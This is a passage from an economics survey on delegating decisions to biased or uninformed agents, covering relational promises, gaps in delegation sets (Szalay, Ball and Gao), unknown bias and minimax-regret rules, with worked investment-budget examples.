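When the bias is small, a neutral mediator helps very little, while a binding decision removes most of the loss. A full handover achieves nearly as much as the cap, so a principal who can give up control but cannot enforce a limit is only slightly worse off.

When the bias is above 0.25, the principal does better with a mediator than with a full handover, which qualifies Dessein's comparison of handover with direct advice. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* makes a similar point about a minister who hears a junior official's advice through a senior one. If the senior official has the opposite bias, his filtering can make the junior's advice more useful, and the minister does better this way than by delegating for some range of disagreement.

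### Promises kept by repetition

Headquarters usually decides on many projects over the years, so if it breaks a promise now, later managers may not trust it. Alonso and Matouschek study a long-lived principal who faces a new agent in every period. Each agent recommends a decision, which the principal is legally free to ignore. If she departs from the rule she is expected to follow, later agents stop trusting her, and from then on she can do no better than the best direct advice allows.

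Let δ be her discount factor, the weight she puts on a loss in the next period relative to the same loss now. Let ŷ be the decision she would like best after hearing the recommendation, and y the one she is supposed to take. She keeps her word if

(y − ŷ)² ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] · (L_advice − L),

where L is her expected loss per period under the rule and L_advice her loss under direct advice. The left-hand side is what she gains by overruling the agent once, and the right-hand side is what she loses in all later periods.

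With a bias of 0.1, headquarters gains at most 0.01 by overruling the manager, but loses about 0.022 in every later period from going back to advice. It can therefore sustain the best cap if δ is at least 0.31. The minimum δ is 0.16 for a bias of 0.05, 0.56 for a bias of 0.2 and 0.95 for a bias of 0.4. At 0.4 the cap is only slightly better than a fixed budget, so headquarters would lose little in each later period by overruling the manager.

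As the bias b shrinks, the temptation falls like b², but the punishment falls only like b/3. Alonso and Matouschek show that, for almost all smooth distributions, a cap is therefore optimal and self-enforcing once the bias is small enough.

A less patient principal cannot let the agent have his ideal decision over any range of states. His choice would reveal the exact state, and she would then change the decision, because it would be b above her own ideal. She can still offer a short list. Suppose headquarters, again facing a bias of 0.1, can credibly accept at most half a million more than it wants. It can then offer 1.17, 3.5 and 7.83 million. The manager's choice separates the states into three ranges, compared with two under advice, and headquarters' loss falls from 0.031 to about 0.018. A δ of 0.17 is enough to sustain this list.

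If the principal always chooses a decision q above the one she prefers, the agent reveals as much as an adviser with a bias of only b − q would. She gets more information but has to accept decisions that are too high. As an example of a list of permitted decisions, Alonso and Matouschek describe a dean who lets a department hire two junior professors or one senior one, but not three juniors. They predict that investments will come in fewer distinct sizes where top managers are impatient, for instance because they change jobs often.

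If a fixed budget is best for the principal even with full commitment, patience does not help her, because she never has a reason to depart from that budget.

Alonso and Matouschek also consider outsourcing, which permanently transfers formal authority to the agent. It leads to the same decisions as full discretion and requires no trust, but it can beat relational delegation only if the principal's commitment power is low. With a bias of 0.1, headquarters' loss under outsourcing is 0.0100, much less than under the three-item list.

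The possibility of outsourcing also makes promises harder to keep. The minimum values of δ above assume that headquarters can do no better than rely on advice after a breach. If it could outsource after a breach, it would lose only 0.0013 per period by breaking its word, and the cap would require a δ of at least 0.88. The requirement would become stricter as the bias shrank, because a full handover would be almost as good as the cap.

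A principal who sets a fixed wage in advance gives the agent more freedom. Headquarters can pay a manager less if he values his freedom, so it takes his losses into account as well as its own. With equally likely states, the best cap then rises from 1 − b to 1, or ten million.

The result changes more if the agent is the one with a long career. Alonso and Matouschek give the example of British civil servants, who advise one government after another. A patient enough adviser reports the state truthfully and lets each government do what it wants. With a bias of 0.1, he loses 0.01 each time, compared with 0.041 if governments distrust him.

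### When a public forecast changes the bias

The manager's bias may depend on something neither party knows yet, such as future demand. Headquarters could commission a forecast that both would see before he gives his advice. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* shows that the value of such a forecast depends on whether headquarters can commit.

Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, and demand affects only what the manager wants. Without a forecast, he acts on his expected bias of 0.1.

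| Arrangement | Loss without a forecast | Loss with a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Direct advice | 0.0308 | 0.0304 |
| Best mediator | 0.0300 | 0.0267 |
| Best cap | 0.0087 | 0.0147 |

The forecast replaces a moderate bias with an equal chance of no bias or twice as much. Under a cap, doubling a small bias more than triples the loss, so headquarters prefers not to have the forecast. With a mediator, most of the loss comes from the first small amount of bias, so headquarters gains more from having no bias half the time than it loses from having a larger bias the other half.

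Under direct advice, the best forecast is often vague. In this example, headquarters does best with a forecast that shows there is no bias in about three cases out of ten and otherwise leaves an expected bias of 0.14, which gives headquarters a loss of 0.0289. In general, the best forecast never leaves the expected bias exactly at a level where the manager is about to lose a message, because headquarters gains from a forecast that raises it in some cases and lowers it in others.

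In the paper's main example, the bias is either about 0.025 or 0.26 and averages 0.08. Demand also affects what headquarters wants. Headquarters loses about 0.024 with direct advice and the best forecast. If it can commit to a cap, the loss falls to about 0.007, and it does best without any forecast, even though a forecast would help it predict demand.

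## Agents who must first find out: Szalay's case for banning the middle

So far we have assumed that the manager knows the state of the market without effort. In practice, he often has to find it out, for instance by running a pilot project. He puts in all the effort but gets only part of the benefit, so he tends to do too little research, even if he and headquarters would agree on the right decision in every market.

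Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, shows that when the agent must first gather information, the principal can gain by forbidding the intermediate decisions he would choose if he stayed uninformed. The best delegation set has a gap in the middle even though the agent is unbiased. If he were already informed, the principal would give him full discretion.

Szalay's introductory example applies to a judge who can rule with or without studying the case. The evidence points to guilt with probability 3/8 and to innocence with probability 3/8. Otherwise it is inconclusive, and a compromise verdict is right. The judge loses nothing from the right verdict, 4 from a verdict one step away, and 16 from the opposite verdict. If he doesn't study the case, he chooses the compromise and loses 3 on average, so he studies it only if he counts the effort as a loss of less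 than 3.

If the law bans the compromise, an ignorant judge loses 7 on average. An informed judge loses only 1, because he would choose the compromise only when the evidence is inconclusive. The ban therefore raises the benefit of studying the case from 3 to 6, so he studies it as long as the effort is no worse for him than a loss of 6.

### Making ignorance expensive

In the investment example, the decision is again the change from last year's budget, in units of ten million euros. The state θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and both parties want the change to equal θ. The manager chooses the probability e that his research succeeds, and the effort this takes lowers his own payoff by 0.25e². If the research succeeds, he learns θ exactly; otherwise he learns nothing.

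Under full discretion, an informed manager loses nothing. An uninformed one leaves the budget unchanged and has an expected loss equal to the variance of the state, 1/3. The manager therefore gains 1/3 from learning the state, and he chooses effort e so that its marginal cost, 0.5e, equals this gain, which makes e 2/3. He stays uninformed with probability 1/3, so headquarters' expected loss is 1/3 × 1/3, or 0.111.

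Now suppose headquarters forbids all changes between −g and g. An ignorant manager has to choose −g or g, so he loses 1/3 + g². An informed manager is affected only in states inside the gap, and his average loss is g³/3. His gain from learning is therefore

1/3 + g² − g³/3.

With g = 0.3, the manager may cut or raise the budget by three million or more but may not make a smaller change. The gain from learning rises to 0.414, effort rises from 0.67 to 0.83, and headquarters' loss falls to 0.080.

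| Permitted changes, in millions | Gain from learning | Effort | Principal's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 10 | 0.333 | 0.67 | 0.111 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.292 | 0.58 | 0.163 |
| 3 to 10 | 0.057 | 0.11 | 0.417 |
| −10 to −3, and 3 to 10 | 0.414 | 0.83 | 0.080 |
| −10 to −4.4, and 4.4 to 10 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.029 |
| −10 and 10 only | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.333 |

To raise effort in this example, the set has to exclude the middle while keeping both sides. No single interval can raise effort. An interval that contains zero leaves an ignorant manager as well off as before and can only hurt an informed one. An interval that excludes zero hurts an ignorant manager, but it hurts an informed one even more, because he can no longer respond to half of the possible news.

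The best gap here runs from about −4.4 to 4.4 million. It is just wide enough to ensure that the manager succeeds, so a wider one would only distort his decisions.

The improvement leaves the manager worse off. Counting his effort, his expected loss rises from 0.222 under full discretion to 0.252 with the three-million gap and 0.279 with the gap that is best for headquarters. Headquarters must also refuse exceptions that both parties would welcome, as it must when it gives the sluggish manager two extreme options. Under the three-million rule, both would want an exception whenever research fails, which happens about one time in six.

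### When a narrow gap helps

A narrow gap has almost no effect on an informed manager, since g³/3 is much smaller than g². Its cost to headquarters comes from failed research, which happens with probability 1 − e and now costs g² more. The benefit comes from extra effort. If c(e) is the cost of effort, the manager raises e by approximately g²/c″(e), and each unit of e saves headquarters the old gain from learning, which equals c′(e). A small gap therefore helps if

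c′(e)/c″(e) > 1 − e,

where e is the effort he makes without a gap. With any quadratic cost, the left-hand side is simply e, so the condition becomes e > 1/2. The manager must already be fairly diligent for the gap to be worthwhile. If he seldom succeeds, the restriction mostly punishes failure and rarely improves a decision.

If the cost of effort is 0.5e², for example, effort under full discretion is only 1/3. Every symmetric gap then makes headquarters worse off, and a gap of three million on each side raises its loss from 0.222 to 0.252.

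The test applies only to narrow gaps, though. With a cost of 0.35e², effort without a gap is 0.48, so a narrow gap hurts slightly. But a wider gap that forbids changes of less than about 6.9 million makes success certain and cuts headquarters' loss from 0.175 to 0.110. A principal who gave up after a small restriction brought no improvement would miss this gain.

Once the cost of research falls far enough, headquarters needs a smaller gap. At a cost of 0.2e², a gap of about 2.7 million on each side is enough to make success certain. At e²/6, the manager is certain to succeed even with full discretion, so headquarters has no reason to restrict him.

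### Szalay's general results

Szalay allows any distribution of the state with positive density over its range. The agent's loss from a bad decision is α times the principal's, so a larger α means he cares more about getting the decision right. The agent is so averse to income risk that bonuses cannot motivate him, and the principal pays a fixed wage just high enough for him to accept the job. That wage must compensate him for his effort and his losses from bad decisions, so she chooses the delegation set that is best for the two of them together.

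Szalay's first theorem shows that, whatever the distribution, the best set contains every feasible decision except possibly those in a gap centred on the average state. To make an ignorant agent miss the average by g, the principal must remove every decision closer to the average than g. Removing any other decision would hurt only an informed agent and so weaken his reason to learn.

The second theorem confirms that effort always rises with the width of the gap. The third gives the condition under which a narrow gap benefits the two parties together:

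c′(e)/c″(e) > (1 + α)(1 − e).

This condition is stricter than the one for headquarters alone, because the wage must now cover the manager's losses too. With a quadratic cost and α = 1, effort must exceed 2/3. In the example above, effort is exactly 2/3, and a very narrow gap slightly raises the parties' combined loss. The wide gap still lowers the combined loss, including effort, from 0.333 to 0.308. If the agent would accept the job even at the lowest possible wage, the principal can ignore the agent's losses and the weaker condition applies.

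Szalay also finds that the best gap widens and then narrows as the agent cares more about the decision, because an agent who hardly cares responds too little to the restriction and one who cares a great deal needs no encouragement. For part of the range, the proof covers only the smallest locally best gap. The example with a cost of 0.35e² shows that this gap may not be the best overall.

In most of the paper, the marginal cost of effort rises without limit as success becomes certain, so research sometimes fails. Gaps may then be much smaller. In one of Szalay's numerical examples, with all states equally likely, the best gap removes about 4.5% of the possible decisions. When nearly all the probability is on the two extreme states, it removes about 17%, and if middle states are rare enough, the agent is allowed only the two extreme decisions.

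The gap's symmetry depends on losses being the same on both sides, and its precise shape depends on research revealing either everything or nothing. If the agent's effort instead makes a noisy signal more precise, Szalay finds that a wider gap still encourages effort when the state and the noise are normally distributed. But the best set is then very hard to characterise.

Szalay mentions two practical examples, competition authorities that must either approve or oppose a merger and political science departments that must either reject a job candidate or pay for a campus visit, with no preliminary interview. These examples show that such rules exist, but not that anyone adopted them to encourage research. The rules may have other purposes, and an expert who cares about his reputation may investigate even when middle options are allowed.

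### If the principal can also pay

Szalay then drops the aversion to income risk and lets pay depend on what the agent reports, though not on whether the decision turns out well. (If pay could depend on that too, the principal could make the agent bear the full consequences of his advice, and no restriction would be necessary.)

The principal now punishes ignorance with lower pay. If the agent admits that he found nothing, she takes the average decision, which is the right one given what they know. She still has to distort the decisions she takes when he reports a finding. Otherwise an agent who found nothing could claim to have learned that the state was exactly average, and get the same decision with higher pay.

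The best contract therefore exaggerates the agent's news. In the investment example, it is

y = γ + (1 − γ)θ

for positive states, with the mirror image for negative ones. With α = 1 and the cost of 0.25e², γ is about 0.19. If the manager reports that the market warrants an increase of five million, headquarters grants about six. If he reports that he found nothing, the budget stays the same and his pay is lower. His effort is 0.92, and the parties' combined loss is 0.287, compared with 0.308 for the best gap without such payments.

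The permitted decisions now have two gaps, from −1.9 million to zero and from zero to 1.9 million. With payments, some distortion is always worthwhile under Szalay's conditions on the distribution and the cost of effort, whereas without them the principal may do best to leave the agent free. The middle option remains permitted here only because headquarters can attach a financial penalty to it.

### A biased agent who has to investigate

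Ball and Gao study an agent who must work to learn and who wants higher decisions than the principal does. They assume that a cap would be best if he were already informed, so any gap in the permitted decisions must come from the need to make him learn or from the possibility that he fails to learn.

This example uses the earlier manager, with a bias of 0.2 and a state equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so decisions are again total investments. When he is uninformed, he wants to invest seven million and headquarters wants to invest five. His effort costs 0.05e². The next table starts with the cap that is best for an informed manager and then changes it step by step.

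| Permitted investments, in millions | Effort | Principal's loss |
|---|---|---|
| up to 8 | 0.62 | 0.065 |
| up to 6, or exactly 8 | 0.71 | 0.048 |
| up to 6, or 8 to 9.5 | 0.87 | 0.041 |
| up to 5.5, or 8.5 to 9.5 | 0.98 | 0.036 |

When headquarters bans investments between six and eight million, an uninformed manager is indifferent between those two amounts and, by assumption, picks six, which headquarters prefers. Without the ban he would invest seven. The ban therefore makes him worse off if he stays uninformed, and it brings his uninformed decision closer to what headquarters wants. Raising the cap lets him overinvest more in strong markets, but it also gives him more to gain from discovering that the market is strong.

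Ball and Gao call a set of this kind hollow. It has a gap around the decision the agent would like best if he were ignorant, and a cap above the one that suits an informed agent. They prove that any optimal set is either hollow or has one of two other forms:

- An interval, with a cap between the decisions that the principal and the agent would each choose if ignorant.
- An interval plus one isolated "high point", a decision that both parties consider too high in every state.

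If states are equally likely and the bias is constant and at most 1/4, the best set is hollow for every allowed cost function. Up to that point, the uninformed manager's favourite decision, 1/2 + b, lies below the informed manager's cap, 1 − b, so headquarters has good reason to permit some decisions above that favourite.

With a larger bias, permitting extreme actions does direct harm, and the extra research may not make up for it. An interval is best if effort responds to the first incentives but soon stops responding to further ones. Once the bias reaches about 0.36, a hollow set that stays within the range of the agent's ideal actions is never best.

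The high point is the strangest of the three. Suppose the bias is 0.3 and headquarters permits investments of up to five million or exactly 20 million. An uninformed manager wants eight million and takes five. He would take 20 million only if he learned that the state was above 0.95, and even then both he and headquarters would consider it excessive. Still, the option gives him a further reason to investigate.

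Ball and Gao construct a case in which such a set is optimal, using a cost function under which effort jumps from almost nothing to a low level once the gain from learning passes a threshold. When they searched numerically with a smoother cost function, they found no such case. High points therefore look like a theoretical possibility that firms are unlikely to need.

### Why a little bias can help

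If the agent is unbiased, he and the principal prefer the same decision when he is uninformed, so any gap in the permitted decisions that hurts him when he fails to learn more hurts her equally. With a small bias, their preferred decisions differ, and she can forbid his while permitting one closer to hers.

For example, the unbiased manager who must change the budget by at least three million could be replaced by one with a bias of 0.05, and the whole set moved up by half a million. The new manager must then either cut the budget by at least 2.5 million or raise it by at least 3.5 million. Relative to his own ideals, his choices are the same as the unbiased manager's, so he makes the same effort, 0.83.

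When his research fails, he is indifferent between the two edges and cuts the budget by 2.5 million, half a million closer to what headquarters wants. When it succeeds, he overshoots slightly. Headquarters' loss falls from 0.0800 to 0.0773. For any fixed gap moved in this way, the change in its loss is

b² − 2(1 − e)gb,

which is negative for small b as long as the gap is positive and research sometimes fails. The benefit is proportional to the bias and the harm to its square.

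Ball and Gao prove that headquarters prefers some small constant bias to none whenever an unbiased agent's effort under full discretion satisfies c′(e)/c″(e) > 1 − e. This is the earlier condition for a narrow gap to help the principal. Their theorem requires quadratic losses, a symmetric distribution and a marginal cost high enough that the agent never chooses enough effort to guarantee success. The last assumption excludes cases like the wide gap in the first example, where success is certain. The agent then never decides in ignorance, so the argument no longer applies.

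They calculate the benefit of bias when all states between 0 and 1 are equally likely and effort e reduces the agent's payoff by k[(1 − e) ln(1 − e) + e]. Some bias helps the principal if k is below 1/12, and the best bias is never more than about 0.045. At k = 0.08, the best bias is 0.036, which lowers her loss by about 0.0007 compared with no bias, out of a total of roughly 0.03. A principal choosing between candidates should therefore not worry about a slight disagreement, but she has little reason to seek one.

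### Where banning a decision never helps

In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) also study an agent who has to learn, but they find that the principal can never gain by restricting the agent's choices. Their model has a finite number of states, each with one correct action. Both parties get 1 if the action is correct and 0 otherwise. The principal and the agent start with the same beliefs, and the agent can choose any kind of research, at a cost proportional to the expected reduction in his uncertainty.

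The difference comes mainly from the payoffs. Under quadratic loss, an uninformed agent chooses a compromise, which is rarely exactly right but never very wrong. Szalay's judge chooses the compromise verdict even though inconclusive evidence, the state in which that verdict is right, has a probability of only 1/4. Conviction and acquittal are each right with probability 3/8, so he would choose one of them if only the exactly correct verdict counted.

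When only the exactly correct action has any value, an uninformed agent picks the action most likely to be correct, and this is the worst one to ban. Suppose the three states have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Perfect research raises the agent's chance of being right from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. If the principal bans the most likely action, research raises that chance only from 0.3 to 0.5, a gain of 0.2. The ban therefore leaves the agent with less to gain from research, and it makes the principal worse off whether or not the agent does any.

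This calculation assumes, as Szalay's model does, that research either succeeds or fails, so the contrast does not depend on the agent's freedom to choose what to learn. Ilinov and colleagues assume more flexible research. They argue that banning the most likely action would make the agent learn more, but that the errors the ban forced on him would harm the principal more than the extra learning helped her.

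They recommend choosing a different agent instead. A principal who is fairly sure which action is right should hire an agent who leans the same way but is less sure, because he will investigate more. The agent's odds on any two states should be the square root of hers. If she gives one of two states a probability of 80% (odds of four to one), she should choose an agent who gives it about 67% (two to one). Unlike the benefit of disagreement in Ball and Gao, this one requires no restriction on the agent's choices.

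Whether a ban can help thus depends on whether an uninformed agent would choose a compromise or a best guess. Compromises are usually possible when setting a budget, but may not be when a doctor is choosing among treatments for different diseases.

### Agents who may already know

Sometimes the agent cannot control his chance of being informed, for instance because he is new to the job. Semenov (2012), in *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent*, models a biased agent who has a fixed probability of knowing nothing, and a principal who cannot tell whether he is informed. A gap in the permitted choices then has no effect on the agent's effort to become informed, but it still changes what he chooses when uninformed.

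Suppose the bias is 0.2, the states are equally likely, and there is a 5% chance that the manager is ignorant. Headquarters should then permit investments of up to about 6.2 million or between 7.8 and 8 million, banning the range in between. This gap leads an ignorant manager to invest 6.2 million instead of 7 million. It is wide considering how rarely he is ignorant, because it adds little to headquarters' loss when he is informed. But it lowers the expected loss only from 0.0340 to 0.0331.

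The gap also fits the earlier test for a cap, which failed if the density fell too fast. An ignorant agent behaves like a type with the average ideal, so a small chance of ignorance puts a spike of probability at that ideal, and the density falls steeply just above it.

Semenov finds that the optimal delegation set is two intervals when the bias is small, an interval plus one separate decision when it is medium, and a single interval when it is large. With two intervals, the cap stays where it would be for an informed agent, which is eight million in the example. Ball and Gao's principal raises the cap to encourage research, a motive that is absent here.

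The benefit from bias also disappears. The published version of Semenov's *Delegation to a possibly ignorant agent* (2018) shows that with constant bias, the principal gains when the bias is smaller or the agent is more likely to be informed.

Kováč and Krähmer study an agent who privately knows from the start how well he will be able to interpret evidence that arrives later. The principal can offer him a menu of delegation sets. The agent picks a set, then receives the evidence and chooses a decision from that set. Kováč and Krähmer prove that such a menu can achieve anything a more complicated procedure could.

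A menu can restrict one kind of agent without restricting the other. Headquarters could offer a choice between a fixed budget now and the right to choose later from a list that excludes that amount. A manager who expects to learn little may take the fixed budget, while one who expects clear evidence chooses the list. If headquarters instead put all these amounts in a single set, the second manager could choose the fixed amount too.

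Ball and Gao summarise the 2016 version, in which the agent starts with one of two private signals and later learns the state perfectly. They report that the best single set is an interval, which is also the best arrangement overall if the bias is small enough. Whenever a menu of sets does strictly better, it includes sets that are not intervals. A small bias therefore favours an interval when information arrives by itself, but a set with the middle removed when the agent has to work for it.

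### Effort that changes the state itself

In all these models, research provides information about the market but doesn't change it. In *Delegation with Endogenous States*, Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon (2024) consider a manager whose effort attracts customers to a new branch. He always sees how many customers he has found, and he and headquarters agree on how large the branch should be for that number. But headquarters also cares about the number itself, while the manager has to put in the effort to find the customers.

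Suppose effort e makes the state equally likely to be anywhere between e and 1 + e, at a cost to him of 0.1e². Under full discretion he can always match the investment to the market, so he gains nothing from a stronger one and makes no effort. Now let headquarters set a floor at y. The floor forces him to invest too much in weak markets, and his expected loss from it is (y − e)³/3 as long as it lies within the range of states. He chooses e so that

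(y − e)² = 0.2e.

To get an effort of 0.2 from the manager, headquarters must set a floor of 0.4, or four million euros. The manager then works to reduce the chance of ending up with an expensive branch and few customers.

The shape of the set depends on how effort changes the range of states. Gerardi and colleagues assume that all states in the range are equally likely and that the ends of the range change in proportion to effort. They find four cases.

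| Effect of more effort on the range | Form of the best set |
|---|---|
| both ends rise | a floor |
| both ends fall | a cap |
| the range narrows | a floor and a cap |
| the range widens | a gap |

The range narrows when care brings the outcome closer to a target, as when a manager screens job candidates to build a balanced team. It widens when effort means trying something new. An official who adapts an existing project can be fairly sure of middling quality, while a project developed from scratch may turn out much better or much worse. The mayor makes the safe project less attractive to the official by forbidding middling budgets.

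This gap looks like Szalay's but works differently. Szalay's agent wants the middle because he doesn't know the state, whereas the official knows the quality of his project and wants a middling budget because his lack of effort has made the project middling.

Gerardi and colleagues find that, in every case except the narrowing range, the principal may have to give the agent more discretion rather than less to induce greater effort. This is because the agent's effort moves the states as well as changing how often the restriction binds.

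## When the principal does not know the agent's aims or the odds

So far, headquarters has known how much the manager wants to overinvest and how likely each kind of market is. A firm entering a new market may know neither. If it can put probabilities on what it doesn't know, it can average over the possibilities as before. Otherwise it needs a worst-case criterion, which judges each rule by how it performs with the least favourable manager or market that the firm cannot rule out.

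### One cap for managers of unknown bias

Suppose the new manager's bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, all states θ from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and headquarters' ideal investment is θ. If headquarters knew the bias, it would cap investment at nine million euros for a bias of 0.1 and six million for a bias of 0.4. It can't simply let the manager choose between these caps, because a manager with the larger bias would also choose the nine-million cap.

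If it sets one cap c for both, raising the cap slightly changes its expected loss from a manager with bias b at the rate b² − (1 − c)². The best common cap is therefore

c = 1 − √E[b²],

as long as this is no lower than the largest possible bias. Here it is about 7.1 million, compared with 7.5 million for a manager whose bias is known to be 0.25, the average of the two. Uncertainty about the bias lowers the cap because large biases do disproportionate harm. Headquarters' loss is 0.047, compared with 0.042 if it could tell the managers apart.

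Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, asks whether headquarters can do better with a menu of delegation sets than with a single set. The manager knows his bias when he picks a set from the menu, then learns the state and chooses a decision from that set. Each party's loss is the distance between the decision and that party's ideal, raised to some power. If the power is 2 or more, one cap for everyone is optimal, regardless of how many biases are possible or how likely each one is. If the power is below 2 and every bias is below 1/2, a menu is better, and some of its sets have gaps.

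A menu of intervals can't help, because headquarters wants to give the more biased manager a lower cap, while he is the one more attracted to high investments. A gap can separate the two managers. Suppose each party's loss is simply the distance from its ideal, so the best common cap is 7.5 million. (Tanner's version of the example gives seven million, but 7.5 million yields a lower loss.) Headquarters could instead offer these two sets:

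- up to 4 million, or from 6 to 7.5 million,
- from 4 to 7.35 million.

The less biased manager picks the set with the gap because he values small investments in weak markets. The other manager never wants less than four million, so he accepts a slightly lower cap to avoid the gap. The gap doesn't add to headquarters' loss, since it raises investment in some states by as much as it lowers it in others, and the manager never invests less than headquarters wants in those states. But the benefit to headquarters is small, with its loss falling from 0.1763 to 0.1752.

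With quadratic loss, filling a gap helps headquarters as much as it helps the manager. Headquarters can therefore fill the gap and lower the top of the set until the less biased manager is as well off as before. Lowering the top hurts headquarters less than it hurts that manager, so headquarters gains overall, and the more biased manager finds the new set no more attractive than the old one. Repeating this step leaves only intervals, and a single cap does better than any menu of intervals.

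Tanner mentions that American regulators let regional telephone companies choose between price caps and earnings-sharing plans. His result suggests that such menus suit a principal for whom large misses are not much worse than small ones.

### Tying many decisions together

A principal who delegates several decisions at once may not need to know the agent's bias. In the earlier example with two markets, fixing the total at ten million gave a loss of 0.083 whatever the manager's bias. Separate caps of 7.1 million give a loss of 0.094 if his bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4.

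Frankel (2014), in *Aligned Delegation*, studies a principal who judges a rule by its result with the worst type of agent. Under the best rules, all types of agent behave identically, as if they shared the principal's preferences. Frankel calls this property aligned delegation. Such a rule may be a budget, a ranking or a sequential quota.

To use a ranking, headquarters could set aside two, five and eight million for three branches and ask the manager which branch should get which amount. A manager who wants more money for every branch would still give the eight million to the strongest one. But if he secretly favours one branch, he may rank it first regardless of its market. The method therefore needs some agreement about which branches deserve more, even if the parties disagree about how much to spend overall.

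### An agent whose second choices are unknown

A principal may know the agent's ideal decision in every state but not know what he will choose if that decision is forbidden. Models with quadratic loss assume the answer, which is that the agent takes the permitted decision nearest his ideal. Alonso, Gan and Hu drop this assumption in *Robust Delegation* (2026) and find that the best delegation set is then convex, meaning that it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its members. When there is only one decision to make, a convex set is an interval.

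If the manager's ideal falls in a gap, he may choose either edge, depending on how he feels about overshooting and undershooting. A cautious principal assumes he will choose the edge that is worse for her. If she fills the gap, he chooses his ideal, which lies between the edges. As long as she likes decisions less the further they are from her own ideal, his ideal is no worse for her than the worse edge, so filling the gap never hurts her in the worst case.

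In the sluggish manager example, headquarters wanted 4θ − 1.5, the manager wanted θ, and the best set contained only −0.5 and 1.5. The loss was 1/3 only because the manager always took the option nearer to θ. If he took the option that was worse for headquarters in every state, the loss would be 4.33. Under full discretion he chooses θ, so the loss is 0.75 however he ranks the other options. Full discretion is therefore the best set for a headquarters that knows nothing about that ranking.

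The best interval is the same as before, because a manager who wants more than the cap allows takes the cap, whatever the exact form of his loss. In the standard case of constant bias and equally likely states, headquarters should therefore keep the cap at 1 − b. In a 2025 presentation of the work, Alonso and colleagues add that if an interval is best for some degree of uncertainty about the agent's preferences, it remains best when the principal is even less certain.

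An agent who makes several decisions has more ways to evade the purpose of a restriction. Suppose the manager wants to invest eight million in one market and six million in another, and headquarters limits the total to ten million. Under quadratic loss he would cut each investment by two million. A manager with other priorities might put all ten million into the first market and nothing into the second. Elaborate rules are open to this kind of manipulation because they force the agent to choose among second-best options, and the principal does not know how he will choose.

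The budgets in Frankel's work avoid this problem because every type of agent he considers divides the money as the principal would. Alonso and colleagues allow for a manager who would give one market too little so that the other gets more.

Worst-case reasoning can lead to more discretion or less. In one of Alonso and colleagues' examples, the state is a point in a disk. The agent wants the decision to match the state, while the principal wants it to be only a fraction λ of the way from the centre to the state. If she knows how he ranks decisions other than his favourite, she lets him choose from a smaller disk. If she doesn't, she should give him full discretion when λ is above 1/2 and no choice when it is below. At λ = 0.6, he can therefore choose decisions that she would not want in any state.

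They also consider a principal who agrees with the agent on some decisions and disagrees on others. If the parties agree on enough decisions, the principal does best to leave them all to the agent, since limiting a disputed decision may lead the agent to distort the others. Payments do not help this principal, because the agent might care so much about money that he chooses whatever pays most.

*Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) gives a general framework for a designer who has probabilities for some of the agent's private information but not for the rest. The framework covers the case of a principal who knows the distribution of the state but not the agent's trade-offs between decisions.

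### When the odds are unknown

Suppose headquarters knows the manager's preferences but has no idea how likely each market is. He and colleagues use minimax regret. Regret is the difference between the principal's loss and the loss she would have suffered had she known the state. Under quadratic loss, that second loss is zero, so her regret equals her loss. She therefore chooses the rule that minimizes her expected loss in the worst state. Considering every possible distribution instead of every state would give the same rule, because one possible distribution makes the worst state certain.

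With a fixed delegation set, the smallest maximum loss the principal can guarantee is b² or 1/4, whichever is smaller. If the set contains a decision that is ideal for some type, that type chooses it and she loses b². If it contains no such decision, either every type chooses the same decision and she loses at least 1/4 in some state, or some type chooses a decision above 1 + b and she loses more than b². Full discretion is therefore optimal for a bias up to 1/2, and a fixed investment of five million is optimal for a larger bias.

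Like full discretion, the cap at 1 − b keeps headquarters' loss at or below b² in every state. A headquarters that wants a fixed set can therefore use this cap without raising its worst-case loss, and its expected loss will be lower than under full discretion if all states are equally likely.

To improve on b², headquarters has to choose the delegation set at random and announce it before the manager decides. In an example from He et al. with a bias of 1/2, headquarters fixes the investment at 2.5 million with probability 1/3 and allows anything from 5 to 10 million with probability 2/3.

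| State | Loss if investment is fixed at 2.5 million | Loss if 5 to 10 million is allowed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1667 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5625 | 0 | 0.1875 |

The fixed investment does badly in strong markets and the interval in weak ones, so mixing them lowers the worst expected loss from 0.25 to 0.1875.

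### A default, a gap and a random interval

The best random rule lowers the worst loss further, to about 0.166. It always permits a default decision

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b))

and always forbids everything between a₀ and 2b − a₀. Above this gap it may allow an interval, whose floor and cap headquarters draws at random. The worst expected loss is a₀². With a bias of 1/2, the default is 4.08 million and the gap extends to 5.92 million.

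| Bias | Default, in millions | Gap ends at, in millions | Worst loss with the random rule | Worst loss with the best fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.98 | 2.02 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 0.35 | 3.23 | 3.77 | 0.104 | 0.123 |
| 0.5 | 4.08 | 5.92 | 0.166 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 4.88 | 11.12 | 0.239 | 0.250 |

Randomisation cuts the worst loss by a third when the bias is 1/2 but by only 2% when it is 0.2. McGovern and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Carrasco and Moreira that full discretion is optimal when the range of states is unlimited. The formula is consistent with this, since any given bias is then tiny compared with the range.

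To derive the rule, He and colleagues first let headquarters attach any lottery to each report. As before, only the mean m(θ) and variance of each lottery matter. Combining headquarters' loss with the incentive condition shows that its expected loss changes with the state at the rate

2b · dm/dθ − 2(m − θ).

At the optimum, the loss is the same in every state where investment responds to the market, so dm/dθ = (m − θ)/b. If the loss were below its maximum in one of these states, headquarters could let the average investment rise faster there and start from a lower amount in the weakest market, where it wants to invest nothing.

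The response stops at state 1 − b, where the manager's ideal is ten million, the most that headquarters ever wants. All higher states get the same lottery, with a mean of 1 − b/2, halfway between headquarters' ideals at 1 − b and 1. Working backwards from there gives

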